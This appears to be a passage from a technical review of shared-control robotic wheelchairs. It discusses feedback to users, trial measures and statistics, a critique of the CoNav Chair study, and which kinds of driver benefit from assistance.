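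The right strength for the force is partly a matter of taste. In *Haptic feedback of front car motion can improve driving control* (2024), 15 people drove with no, soft and strong haptic feedback. Strong feedback reduced their workload significantly more than soft feedback did, but only 7 people liked it, while 12 liked the soft feedback. The feedback was about the car in front, not about who was steering, so the experiment is only a rough guide for wheelchairs, but it does suggest letting users adjust the strength.

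Force feedback through a joystick doesn't help someone who drives by sip-and-puff. A wearable device could vibrate instead, but only on a part of the body where the user has feeling, which excludes the hands after a complete spinal cord injury at the fourth neck vertebra.

### Showing the path and the obstacle

Augmented reality draws computer graphics over the user's view of the room. Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, tested it on a real wheelchair that corrects commands leading to a collision. The driver wore a Microsoft HoloLens headset, which displayed four things:

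- a grey path on the floor, showing where the current command would take the chair in the next two seconds
- green circles where that path met an obstacle, and so where the software was likely to intervene
- a green arrow for the user's command and a red one for the corrected command
- the picture from a rear-facing camera, with the path and the circles drawn over it

Sixteen able-bodied people drove four times along a route that included a narrow passage, taken in both directions, and a 90 cm doorway. For the first three rounds, one group saw the graphics in the headset and the other wore it with nothing displayed. The group that never saw the graphics was faster in every round, including the fourth, when neither group had them, so its members may simply have been better drivers.

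The ratings are more informative. On a scale of 1 to 5, the rear view averaged 4.1, the arrows 3.1, and the path and the circles 2.4 each. The headset could draw only in an area about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 high, so people seldom saw the graphics on the floor. Many misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they were supposed to match the red one.

The display people liked best mainly showed them what was behind them. It also made them turn their heads more slowly while reversing, which could help users with limited neck movement. It might have prevented the confusion over Rolland's swerve around an unseen obstacle more directly than a warning light, since a user who can see the obstacle can understand why the chair swerved.

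*Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020) added eye tracking to the set-up and found that explanations helped users recover more quickly from problems caused by misunderstanding the chair. Recovery time is a better test of feedback than lap time, because a display that slows a driver slightly on every lap can still be worthwhile when something goes wrong.

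Showing users the software's goal may not be enough to make its behaviour predictable. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people wear a HoloLens while steering a robot arm with a game controller. Each person tried the planner's share of control at 25%, 50% and 99%. One group saw no graphics, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and the path the software meant to follow. Only the group that saw both rated the robot as significantly more predictable than the group without graphics did. They also left the controls alone more of the time. Brooks and Szafir count this as accepting help, which is reasonable when the robot is following a safe, expert-demonstrated grasp, but it would be over-reliance in a wheelchair that had inferred the wrong goal.

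### Naming the goal on a screen or aloud

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared on-screen with spoken feedback while keeping the assistance the same. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a joystick, and software blended in help towards the object it predicted they wanted. The feedback either named only the software's top guess or also gave confidence figures for the alternatives. Participants put groceries on shelves in one task and sorted recycling from a cluttered table in the other.

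All four kinds of feedback made the software's guess match the person's goal for more of the time, and made the guess change less often. The software was identical throughout, so the improvement came from people steering differently once they knew what it had inferred. There was no significant difference between the four on either measure, but people had clear preferences:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
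|---|---|---|
| Screen, top guess only | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, with confidence figures | 52% | 16% |
| Speech, top guess only | 12% | 16% |
| Speech, with confidence figures | 0% | 8% |
| No feedback | 12% | 12% |

Participants welcomed more information in the simple task but found it distracting in the cluttered one. Trust rose significantly only with the simplest screen in the sorting task, from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7. Some people preferred brief speech because they could keep their eyes on the work. Wheelchair drivers also have to watch their surroundings, so speech may work better on a wheelchair than it did in these tasks.

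### Matching the signal to the user

None of these experiments with screens, speech or headsets establishes what works for people with sensory or cognitive impairments, but some choices are fairly clear. A blind user needs signals they can hear or feel, and a deaf user needs ones they can see or feel. Fischer, Shi and colleagues studied people with visual-perception deficits driving with a safety assistant in *Modelling User Behaviour While Driving an Intelligent Wheelchair*. A user who doesn't notice things on the left can miss an obstacle right in front of the chair, so a signal should indicate where the obstacle is as well as that the software has intervened.

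A person with dementia may not remember what a light means. Spoken instructions avoid that problem, but the two people who completed the Toronto trial followed only some of them. Bredereke and Lankenau recommend making systems as predictable as possible, because keeping track of alternatives can overload anyone. Predictability matters even more for someone with a poor memory, who would probably gain more from a chair with fewer behaviours than from one that explains everything it does.

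### When the signal comes too late

In the doorway-and-desk case, the chair reaches the doorway in two seconds. A spoken message giving 60% confidence in the doorway and 40% in the desk would take about seven seconds, while the word "doorway" takes about half a second. Even with the single word, a user who then needs a second and a half to respond by sip-and-puff would finish only as the chair arrived. To give that user four seconds to hear the word and respond, the chair would have to approach at 0.25 m/s or less until it was clear that they didn't object.

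The chair can slow down and wait for an answer when it is unsure of the user's goal, but not when it is about to hit something. At Rolland's top speed, a user who reacts in 1.9 seconds, as the quickest driver in the car simulator did, travels 1.6 m before reacting. Braking at 0.5 m/s² takes another 0.7 m, so a warning would have to come 2.3 m before the obstacle. Indoors there is nearly always something within 2.3 m, so the warning would sound all day and the user would stop listening to it. The chair should therefore brake first and explain afterwards, while the user is deciding what to do next.

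## Measuring whether shared control works

A wheelchair that stopped a metre short of every obstacle would avoid collisions, but its user could never reach a desk. A trial therefore needs several measures, including at least one that gets worse when the software interferes too much. Researchers have not settled on a standard set. Loke and colleagues cite *A scoping review of powered wheelchair driving tasks and performance-based outcomes* (Bigras, Owonuwa and colleagues, 2020) as finding little consistency in tasks or measures. Most studies report collisions, time and the chair's path, and few look at what the user does with the controls.

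### What each measure misses

| Measure | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|
| Collisions | The chair refused to go where the user wanted, or the course was too easy |
| Completion time | Some runs failed and dropped out of the average |
| Path length | The chair cut corners close to obstacles |
| Clearance | The chair stayed too far from things the user wanted to reach |
| Smoothness of the chair's path | The user was steering roughly against the software |
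| Time on the joystick | The user had given up steering |
| Workload questionnaire | Less effort but more frustration |
| Reactions to a second task | The user neglected the driving |
| Agreement between request and motion | The software did nothing |

A wheelchair's collision rate depends on how collisions are defined. *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* separates collisions, which may force the chair to change course, from grazings, which don't delay it. Its chair had 4.7 collisions and 1.8 grazings per kilometre, against 17 collisions per kilometre for an earlier chair. That rate is 72% lower if grazings are excluded and 62% lower if they are included. The two chairs were tested in different places, so neither percentage is a fair comparison.

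Observers can disagree too. Leblong and colleagues' trial counted a collision only if both observers agreed on it. *Evaluation of power wheelchair driving performance in simulator* used the higher count if the two couldn't agree. Requiring agreement may miss light touches, while using the higher count may include some that never happened, so researchers should choose a rule before the trial.

Researchers can measure smoothness in the chair's motion or in the user's input. Carlson and Demiris measured the jerkiness of the joystick signal, which distinguishes a relaxed driver from one whose rough commands the software is smoothing out. Loke and colleagues counted "bouts", each lasting from when the user starts an input until the control returns to neutral. Fewer, longer bouts suggest that the user is making fewer corrections, though a latched sip-and-puff switch may need few inputs anyway.

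Totals for a whole run don't show where the help worked. Urdiales García, in *The Shared Control Paradigm for Assistive and Rehabilitation Robots*, prefers the Málaga system's moment-to-moment scores for safety, smoothness and directness. A simpler option is to time each doorway, corridor and parking manoeuvre separately. If help saves 10 seconds at a door but adds 10 at a desk, the total doesn't change, even though the delay at the desk may matter a great deal to the user.

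The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. It has six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. If physical demand falls by 30 points and frustration rises by 30, the average stays the same, so researchers should report the scales separately.

Researchers can measure workload during the drive by giving the driver a second task. In Carlson and Demiris's study, a quarter of a tablet screen lit up at random and the driver pressed the matching button as quickly as possible. Slower reactions suggest that the driving takes more attention. The researchers told drivers to put safe driving first, because otherwise they might concentrate on the second task. Pressing buttons wouldn't suit someone who can't use their hands, and spoken answers are awkward for someone who steers with a straw in their mouth.

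Measuring agreement between the user's request and the chair's motion requires a baseline, because the two differ even without assistance. Loke and colleagues found an average difference of 6 degrees in direction and 11% in size with no assistance, caused by the chair's hardware and software. A larger difference isn't necessarily bad. Two of their drivers needed fewer separate inputs in most kinds of task when the software was changing their commands, and felt comfortable with it.

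### Clinical tests and machine standards

The Wheelchair Skills Test, from Dalhousie University in Canada, scores a person on everyday manoeuvres such as turning in place or getting through a door. As *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces* explains, a skill scores 2 if the person completes it safely and without difficulty, 1 if they complete it with collisions, extra effort or too much time, and 0 if they have to abandon it. A driver who hits the door frame can therefore score the same as one who takes too long but doesn't touch it.

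*Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair* adapted 15 of the skills for robotic chairs and scored performance and safety separately, though an unsafe attempt failed on both. All 17 drivers scored 100% with an ordinary joystick, so the automated chair could not score higher. The main comparison also changed the input method along with the automation, because drivers used voice commands with the automation and a joystick without it.

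The test can detect a benefit when drivers have room to improve. In Loke and colleagues' study, the man with impaired vision scored 49% without help and 84% with LUCI. The drivers in Leblong and colleagues' trial had no particular difficulty, and their scores didn't change significantly on any circuit, even the one where collisions fell.

In a questionnaire version of the test, people rate themselves. According to *Wheelchair skills test questionnaire for manual and powered wheelchair users*, version 5.0 covers 25 powered-chair skills in about ten minutes and asks what people can do, how confident they are and what they do in daily life. The last question matters for shared control because people may feel confident with a system but seldom use it. The man with impaired vision gave his highest confidence ratings to driving with REACT, but his lowest ratings for how often he would do the tasks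 that way.

Clinicians have other driving tests, including the Power-Mobility Indoor Driving Assessment and the Power Mobility Road Test. The second draws on the first and mixes structured and unstructured tasks. *Protocol for evaluation of a virtual wheelchair simulator* warns that current methods often fail to assess driving skill and cognitive ability together. This is a serious gap for shared-control chairs because the user may have to notice and correct the software's wrong guesses. A clinician should also repeat the test with the software off to find out what the person could do if the software failed.

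ISO 7176, the international series of wheelchair standards, includes tests of brakes (Part 3), maximum speed, acceleration and deceleration (Part 6), and power and control systems (Part 14). The braking results are useful to a software designer because a planner set for too short a stopping distance will brake too late. But these three parts don't test whether the chair steers toward the door the user wants.

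### Reading the CoNav Chair study

Xu and colleagues tested their CoNav Chair in 2025 with 21 unimpaired adults, 20 of whom had never used a wheelchair. The course ran about 25 m along a narrow corridor, zigzagging between eight whiteboards and past two inflatable dummies. Each person did two runs in each of three modes. In manual mode they drove with a game controller, in autonomous mode they only chose the destination, and in shared mode they could do both.

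| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Runs that ended early | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Average path length | 26.0 m | 25.6 m | 25.3 m |
| Joystick use | 61% | none | 14% |
| People who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

The abstract reports "significantly fewer collisions" with shared control but does not name the comparison. Shared control had significantly fewer collisions than the autonomous mode (p < 0.001), but the difference from manual driving was not significant (p = 0.126). The relevant comparison is with manual driving, since that is what most users would otherwise do. The autonomous mode averaged nearly four collisions per run, and shared control relies on the same kind of planner, so its advantage over the autonomous mode mainly shows that people could steer a poor planner away from obstacles. Path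 length does not reveal this problem, because the autonomous chair took a slightly shorter path than the manual drivers but had six times as many collisions.

Shared control had a third fewer collisions than manual driving, 18 compared with 27. If the 45 collisions were independent and equally likely to happen in either mode, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. A trial would need roughly 180 runs per mode, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The published test, Kruskal–Wallis, treats every run as coming from a different person, although each person contributed six. A test that compares each driver with themselves would fit the design better.

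The order of the modes is a bigger problem. Everyone drove manually first, then rode in autonomous mode, then used shared control. By the time they used shared control, they had been through the course four times and had watched the planner make mistakes. Practice can make a large difference in a few runs. In *A prototype power assist wheelchair that provides for obstacle detection and avoidance*, four blindfolded people drove an obstacle course three times with the same assistance. Three had no collisions after the first run, and most were faster by the third.

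Xu and colleagues gave participants practice in each mode beforehand, but that doesn't remove what participants learned from using the earlier modes. With 21 people and three modes, the study could easily have used three orders, with seven people assigned to each, so that each mode came first, second and third equally often.

Nine runs stopped between 20 and 24 m because of a collision, and Xu and colleagues left them out of the analysis of time and path length. (The paper also gives the number as seven, but its breakdown adds up to nine.) Five of the nine were shared-control runs, so drivers finished 88% of runs with shared control and 95% in each of the other modes. This difference could easily be chance, but the average times don't show it. Leaving out these runs doesn't explain the time shared control saved over manual driving, because the five missing runs would have had to average nearly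 four minutes each to cancel out the saving. Practice could explain some of the time saved.

The low joystick use should also be interpreted cautiously, because several people noticed a delay between their input and the chair's response, which made them push further and then overcorrect. Those who had used a joystick or a wheelchair before were more likely to prefer manual driving, so tests with beginners may not represent experienced wheelchair users.

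The study also had no mode in which the user drove and the software only prevented collisions, so it can't show whether a planner that steers towards a goal adds anything beyond collision prevention.

Other trials have avoided some of these problems. Carlson and Demiris alternated the order of the conditions between participants and recorded only the second lap in each. Leblong and colleagues randomised the order and hid it from both drivers and observers, though a driver may well feel the chair correct itself. They also published each person's collisions, so readers can check whether anyone did worse with help. Loke and colleagues repeated some tasks over several visits and found that the same driver's inputs varied between visits, which can't be seen in a single session.

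### When nobody hits anything

A course can be too easy to show a difference between driving with and without assistance. On the middle circuit in Leblong and colleagues' trial, the 23 drivers had one collision in total without assistance and none with it, so no software could have reduced collisions measurably.

A trial without collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of a collision is p on each run, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collision rate that the results don't rule out with 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for all but small trials. So even if shared control had caused no collisions in its 42 CoNav runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/42, or about 7% per run. At that rate, someone who made ten such trips a day would have about five collisions a week.

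A trial needs about 300 runs without a collision to show that the collision rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures assume independent runs. If some people nearly always collide and others hardly ever do, a second run by the same person adds little information. In the extreme case, 42 runs by 21 people would count as only 21, and the upper limit on the collision rate would rise to about 14%.

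Near misses are more common than collisions, so a trial can measure them with fewer runs. For example, researchers could count every time the chair comes within 5 cm of an obstacle while moving faster than a crawl. They would have to exclude places where the user means to get that close, such as a desk where they park.

### Counting needless interventions

None of these measures isolates help that the user didn't need. Zolotas and Demiris (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, found a cheap way to estimate it from recordings:

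1. Eight healthy people who had used a robotic wheelchair before drove it through three mapped spaces with no assistance. None of them hit anything.
2. The researchers replayed the recorded commands and sensor readings through shared-control software.
3. They measured how often the software would have stepped in. Since these drivers had managed perfectly well alone, they counted every intervention as wrong.

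They used this to compare three ways of predicting the chair's path. The simplest was to assume that the chair would keep its current speed and turning rate. The other two used neural networks, one of which was the researchers' own DiSCVAE (Disentangled Sequence Clustering Variational Autoencoder).

The DiSCVAE learns to compress and reproduce two-second recordings of joystick commands and laser readings. It separates what stays the same in each recording from what changes, and uses the unchanging part to sort the recordings into 13 groups. Nobody labels the groups, but some matched manoeuvres such as reversing or turning on the spot. With a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, the DiSCVAE identified the manoeuvre 82% of the time, compared with 56% for a more conventional network. The test data included a space missing from the DiSCVAE's training data.

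Both neural networks would have caused significantly fewer needless interventions than the simple prediction in all three spaces. The DiSCVAE was significantly better than the other network in only one of them. The 82% is for manoeuvres that the researchers labelled automatically from the chair's motion, so it doesn't show that the software can tell whether a user turning right wants the desk.

Replay suits early design because one set of recordings can test many versions of the software. The rate of needless interventions matters even if it sounds low. Suppose a driver gets into real danger once an hour, and the software always catches it but also steps in needlessly every two minutes. Then 30 of every 31 interventions are needless, and the user has good reason to switch the software off.

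But software that never steps in would score perfectly. A designer should therefore also replay runs that ended in a collision, such as those from the CoNav study's manual mode, and count how many collisions the software would have prevented. A collision-free run can also include a near miss in which the user would have welcomed help.

Replaying a recorded drive can't show how much a needless intervention would hinder the driver. Once the software changed a command, the chair would no longer be where it was in the recording and the driver would react, so the rest of the recording would no longer apply.

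### Giving the software the wrong goal

A trial can measure that drawback by deliberately giving the software a wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa did this with a robot arm, as did Aronson and Short. Jiang's team came close in a wheelchair simulator, because their software couldn't detect the path that drivers had to follow. The CoNav trial didn't test a wrong goal, and neither did Leblong and colleagues or Carlson and Demiris.

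The doorway-and-desk case would make a practical trial on a real chair:

1. Recruit people who use the input device the chair is designed for. Tell them that the software will sometimes have the wrong destination, but not when.
2. Build the doorway from light panels that move when the chair touches them, as Leblong and colleagues did for their circuits, and give a supervisor a stop switch.
3. Before each run, show the driver a card that names the doorway or the desk. Choose the software's goal separately, by lot, so that it matches the card in four runs out of five.
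4. Mix in runs without help and runs with safeguarding alone, in a different order for each driver.
5. Record whether the driver reached the place on the card, how long it took, how far the chair went towards the wrong place, how much steering it took to correct this and whether the driver used the override.

The proportion of runs in which the software has the wrong goal is a compromise. If it is wrong half the time, drivers will learn to distrust it and won't behave as they would in everyday use. If it is wrong once in 50 runs, the trial will take months. If it is wrong in one run in five, 20 drivers who each do 20 assisted runs will provide about 80 runs with a wrong goal.

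Researchers should average the results separately for runs in which the software picked the right goal and runs in which it picked the wrong one, because they chose how often it was wrong. A designer can then weight the two averages for any level of accuracy and work out how often the software must be right to save time overall. Runs in which the driver never reaches the desk have no completion time, so researchers should count them separately instead of dropping them.

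On some runs, the supervisor could swap the card when the chair is halfway to the doorway. The software's goal would be correct at first, and the trial would measure how much harder it is to change direction once the software has become confident in that goal.

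## Which drivers it helps and which it slows

An average over 20 drivers can hide that shared control made some faster and others slower. Designers often expect it to help people who have trouble driving and get in the way of people who don't. NavChair's developers accepted that their software might slow an able-bodied driver, because they built it for people who could not otherwise drive a powered chair.

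### NavChair's able-bodied driver

Simpson and colleagues had one able-bodied person drive a slalom through a crowded room and travel down an empty hallway, ten times each.

| Course and setting | Average time | Average speed | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, no help | 7.09 s | 0.76 m/s | 53 cm |
| Slalom, general obstacle avoidance | 9.35 s | 0.61 m/s | 59 cm |
| Hallway, no help | 4.6 s | 1.45 m/s | 32 cm |
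| Hallway, wall following | 9.13 s | 0.76 m/s | 41 cm |
| Hallway, general obstacle avoidance | 11.27 s | 0.63 m/s | 56 cm |

Help added 32% to the slalom time, and wall following nearly doubled the hallway time. Most of the extra time came from lower speed. Average speed multiplied by time gives a slalom path of about 5.4 m without help and 5.7 m with it, so the detours were small. In wall following, the chair's speed falls in proportion as it gets closer to the nearest obstacle, so the walls of a hallway keep it slow.

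Coarse sonar probably made the chair more cautious too. A single sensor's resolution is worse than 15 degrees, and even the combined map places obstacles only to within about 5 degrees, or 17 cm at 2 m. Better sensors and a less cautious speed rule would reduce both problems, so these times are better evidence about a 1990s prototype than about skilled drivers in general.

In the hallway runs with general obstacle avoidance, the driver held the joystick at 45 degrees to the wall. This would have driven an ordinary chair into the wall, but NavChair reached the end of the hallway in 11.27 seconds. So although NavChair slowed this skilled driver when they steered well, it would have helped them a great deal if they had steered badly.

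### Drivers with something else to do

Carlson and Demiris tested 21 able-bodied people aged 17 to 47, who drove a circuit with three doorways while playing the reaction game on a tablet. The drivers weren't experts, and they had five minutes to get used to each setting and then one practice lap.

Without help, 76% of the drivers had at least one collision. With help, there was one collision in all the trials, which the researchers traced to a broken castor bearing. Laps averaged 32.6 seconds without help and 3.7 seconds (11%) longer with it. Only three drivers were faster with help, and they had lost time without it by hitting something head-on and having to reverse.

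Whether help makes a driver faster seems to depend on the driver's skill. Suppose help adds 5 seconds to a clean lap, and recovering from a collision takes 15. Help then saves time for anyone who would otherwise collide on more than one lap in three. A careful driver loses 5 seconds on every lap and avoids few collisions.

Help also left people with more attention to spare. Their average reaction time at doorways fell from 706 to 521 milliseconds, and their wrong button presses fell from 9.2% to 6.6%. Elsewhere on the route, their reaction time fell from 531 to 470 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. Their eyes moved less, and they agreed less strongly that they had to concentrate hard on driving. But everyone played the game on every recorded lap, so the experiment can't show how much a driver paying full attention would benefit.

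Carlson and Demiris ran the same test with an experienced wheelchair user who has arthritis and a chronic pain condition. Without help she had two minor crashes, both from inattention. She turned too early out of one doorway while looking at the game, and approached another too fast and overshot it. With help she had no such crashes and was marginally faster, and her reaction time away from doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 milliseconds. She was surprised to find the chair easier to manoeuvre with help.

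She also noticed that the chair sometimes overcorrected and couldn't detect overhanging tabletops, though it let her get close enough to a water cooler to pour herself a drink. One person's results can't establish much, but hers are good evidence that a competent driver can benefit.

### Skilled drivers in Rennes

Leblong and colleagues recruited experienced wheelchair users so that a software failure would not endanger anyone. Of the 25 people who enrolled, 23 finished. They included seven people with spinal cord injuries, five with multiple sclerosis, five with cerebral palsy and two with brain damage, one of whom tended not to notice things on the left. The researchers excluded anyone who reported trouble driving safely, needed a special control such as a chin joystick, or couldn't understand the consent form.

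On the hardest circuit, the average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65, while the average time rose from 173.5 to 178.8 seconds, or 3%. The paper's abstract says the module did not reduce speed, but in its results this increase was statistically significant, as was a 2% increase on the easiest circuit. Most people would accept an extra 5 seconds on a 3-minute drive to avoid two-thirds of the collisions.

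But five of the 23 had more collisions with help than without. The published counts for each driver make it possible to sort them by how they did alone:

| Collisions without help | Drivers | Their total without help | Their total with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 6 | 33 | 2 |

The sorting produces part of this pattern, so the pattern supports the common claim less strongly than it appears to. A driver with no collisions can't have fewer, and some of those with four or more were probably driving worse than usual that day.

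A fairer method is to judge skill on a different circuit. Seven drivers had collisions without help on the easiest circuit, which they drove two weeks before the hardest. On the hardest circuit, help cut this group's collisions from 14 to 5 (64%) and the other 16 drivers' collisions from 32 to 10 (69%), so the weaker drivers gained no more than the others. The easy circuit is a crude test of skill and the groups are small, so a real difference could still exist, but the trial doesn't show one.

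The Rennes team then tested the module with 18 people who had trouble driving. On the hardest of three circuits, their average fell from 7.3 collisions to 1.33, with no significant loss of speed. They avoided about six collisions each, while the skilled drivers avoided between one and two. The percentage reductions were much closer, at 82% and 67%. People who drive badly have more collisions to prevent, so they can benefit more even if the software prevents a similar share of everyone's collisions.

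### Older drivers and people with dementia

Li, Chen and Wang adjust the user's share of control in real time, using scores for safety, comfort and obedience. In tests at a home for older people, they found this made driving much easier. The drivers were 75 to 84 years old and had trouble getting around, but none had a cognitive impairment, so the result doesn't cover many of the people who are refused powered chairs by care homes.

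The Toronto trial, by How and colleagues, did recruit such people. Five residents of a care home enrolled, but three withdrew because of scheduling, lack of interest and an unrelated illness. The other two drove an obstacle course on five days with the anti-collision system and on five days without it. One, aged 69, scored 25 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which indicates mild impairment. The other, aged 62, scored 13, which indicates moderate impairment.

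Both drivers had fewer collisions with the system and found driving less demanding. The first person made 100% of right turns without a collision, up from 10%, but only 70% of left turns, down from 80%. The second person drove the straight section without a collision 100% of the time, up from 70%. The system did not change the first person's time. The second person, who had the more severe impairment, took longer with it, perhaps because they followed only 56% of the spoken prompts, but their times improved over the five days.

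Slowness matters to these drivers too. Ten residents of Canadian care homes, aged 62 to 98 and with mild or moderate cognitive impairment, tried a chair in which a researcher with a wireless joystick stood in for the software. The researchers explained this before each driving session, but some residents' comments suggested that they thought the chair was acting on its own. The residents preferred the chair to steer round obstacles rather than stop in front of them in 28 of 50 comparisons, and preferred it to stop in 9.

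Their needs also changed with the day and the task. One man wanted the chair to drive him to the dining room when his Parkinson's symptoms were bad, but wanted to drive himself at other times. The most experienced driver in the group said the system made no difference to him. A single label such as "impaired" would have been a poor predictor of how much help any of them wanted.

There is less evidence about brain injury. How and colleagues summarise a trial in which two people with traumatic brain injuries and three with cerebral palsy used a chair that follows preset paths. With help, all five completed the course without collisions and moved the joystick less. But following a preset path removes most of the steering, so this result may not carry over to a chair that has to infer where the user is going.

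### Good judgement and a poor input device

A driver who judges gaps very well can still hit the door frame when steering with a straw, because the straw offers only four commands. The case studies by Loke and colleagues include one such man. The table gives each driver's score on the skills test, with the number of safety incidents in brackets.

| Driver | No help | LUCI speed limits | LUCI and REACT |
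|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick, motor neurone disease | 91% (3) | 92% (3) | 90% (2) |
| Sip-and-puff, spinal cord injury | 84% (16) | 89% (9) | 96% (3) |
| Joystick, cerebral palsy and impaired vision | 49% (33) | 84% (4) | 79% (7) |

The first man was already a skilled driver, and help hardly changed his results. With both kinds of help, the sip-and-puff driver scored higher than the first man, but their scores aren't strictly comparable because the sip-and-puff driver skipped most of the reversing tasks. The third man gained the most, but from speed limits alone.

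Results from three people who differ in diagnosis, eyesight and input device can't show which difference mattered. The best evidence about the input device comes from Ezeh and colleagues' simulator, where the software's help significantly reduced collisions when drivers used the head array or the sip-and-puff switch, but not when the same drivers used the joystick. Their skill at judging gaps was the same with all three, so the difference must have come largely from the input device.

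People who need help with a device may still want to drive it themselves. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) cites a study in which powered wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep as much control as possible. They also have a practical reason to keep control, because a wrong guess by the software has worse consequences for them.

In the doorway-and-desk case, suppose correct help saves a sip-and-puff driver 10 seconds and wrong help adds 27 because backing out is so slow. Help then saves this driver time on average if the software is right more than 73% of the time (27/37). For an attentive joystick driver who gets through doorways cleanly, even correct help might add a second, in which case no level of accuracy would save time. If the same driver is reading a message and about to clip the door frame, correct help could save 15 seconds.

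### Slower but still preferred

The kind of help matters as much as the amount. In *Integrating Human Inputs with Autonomous Behaviors on an Intelligent Wheelchair Platform*, Parikh, Grassi and colleagues (2007) recruited 50 people to drive through two rooms while doing mental arithmetic and to pick up an object near the route if they could reach it. They analyzed results from 43 of them. None had a disability, because the chair was too big and awkward to take to disabled users.

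| | Manual | Shared | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 70.5 s | 78.1 s | 68.5 s |
| Joystick movements per minute | 32 | 14 | none |

In the shared mode, the chair drove towards a goal and the person could take over at any time. This mode was the slowest, which the researchers attribute more to the planner than to the drivers' skill. The planner brought the chair closer to obstacles than people would have gone by themselves. When it did, they took over, drove cautiously and set off the collision avoidance more often. A planner that kept further away might have removed the delay.

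All three modes had collision avoidance switched on, so the comparison shows what goal-seeking adds to a chair that already avoids collisions. The shared mode reduced the work of steering but not the trip time. More than half the participants found it more frustrating than manual driving, yet an overwhelming majority preferred it overall. The autonomous mode was the fastest, but it frustrated people most and often didn't bring them within reach of the object. Time is therefore a poor measure of what a driver wants from a trip that includes a stop on the way.

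### Whether anyone has tested the claim directly

None of these trials tested the claim. That would take a test for a statistical interaction, which checks whether help changes the results of less skilled drivers more than those of skilled ones, by more than chance would explain.

Eight of the 17 drivers in *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair* were healthy, as Leblong and colleagues note, but the perfect joystick scores left no difference in skill to examine. How and colleagues describe a trial of a chair called Hephaestus with able-bodied drivers and four disabled ones. The disabled drivers preferred having help, even though it made the courses take longer and didn't prevent every collision. In the Rome trials, more able patients often fought the chair and did worse than the others. This suggests that the blending method used there hinders more able drivers, but it doesn't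 show that a chair that intervenes only near obstacles would do the same.

Recent studies have mostly recruited one kind of driver, so they can't show which drivers benefit more than others. The 21 people who tested the CoNav Chair for Xu and colleagues in 2025 had no impairments. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, a 2026 study of autonomous chairs, tested 20 able-bodied people in their twenties and recommends a default indoor speed of about 5 km/h, more than four times the speed at which the care-home residents drove. Loke and colleagues did recruit disabled drivers, but one of the four dropped out after a single driving session because the research chair couldn't provide the seating he needed. Trials tend to lose the people with the greatest needs this way, and those people's results could be better or worse than those of the drivers who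 remain.

A proper test would also need many more drivers. The Rennes trial detected an average benefit with 23. Detecting an equally large difference in benefit between two groups takes about four times as many people, or 92, because each group contains only half the drivers and the uncertainties in the two averages combine. The researchers would have to measure skill on a separate day, to avoid mistaking one bad run for a lack of ability, and test each person with and without a distraction, preferably with more than one input device. Otherwise they couldn't tell a skilled driver who is tired, busy or steering by breath from someone who can't judge a gap.
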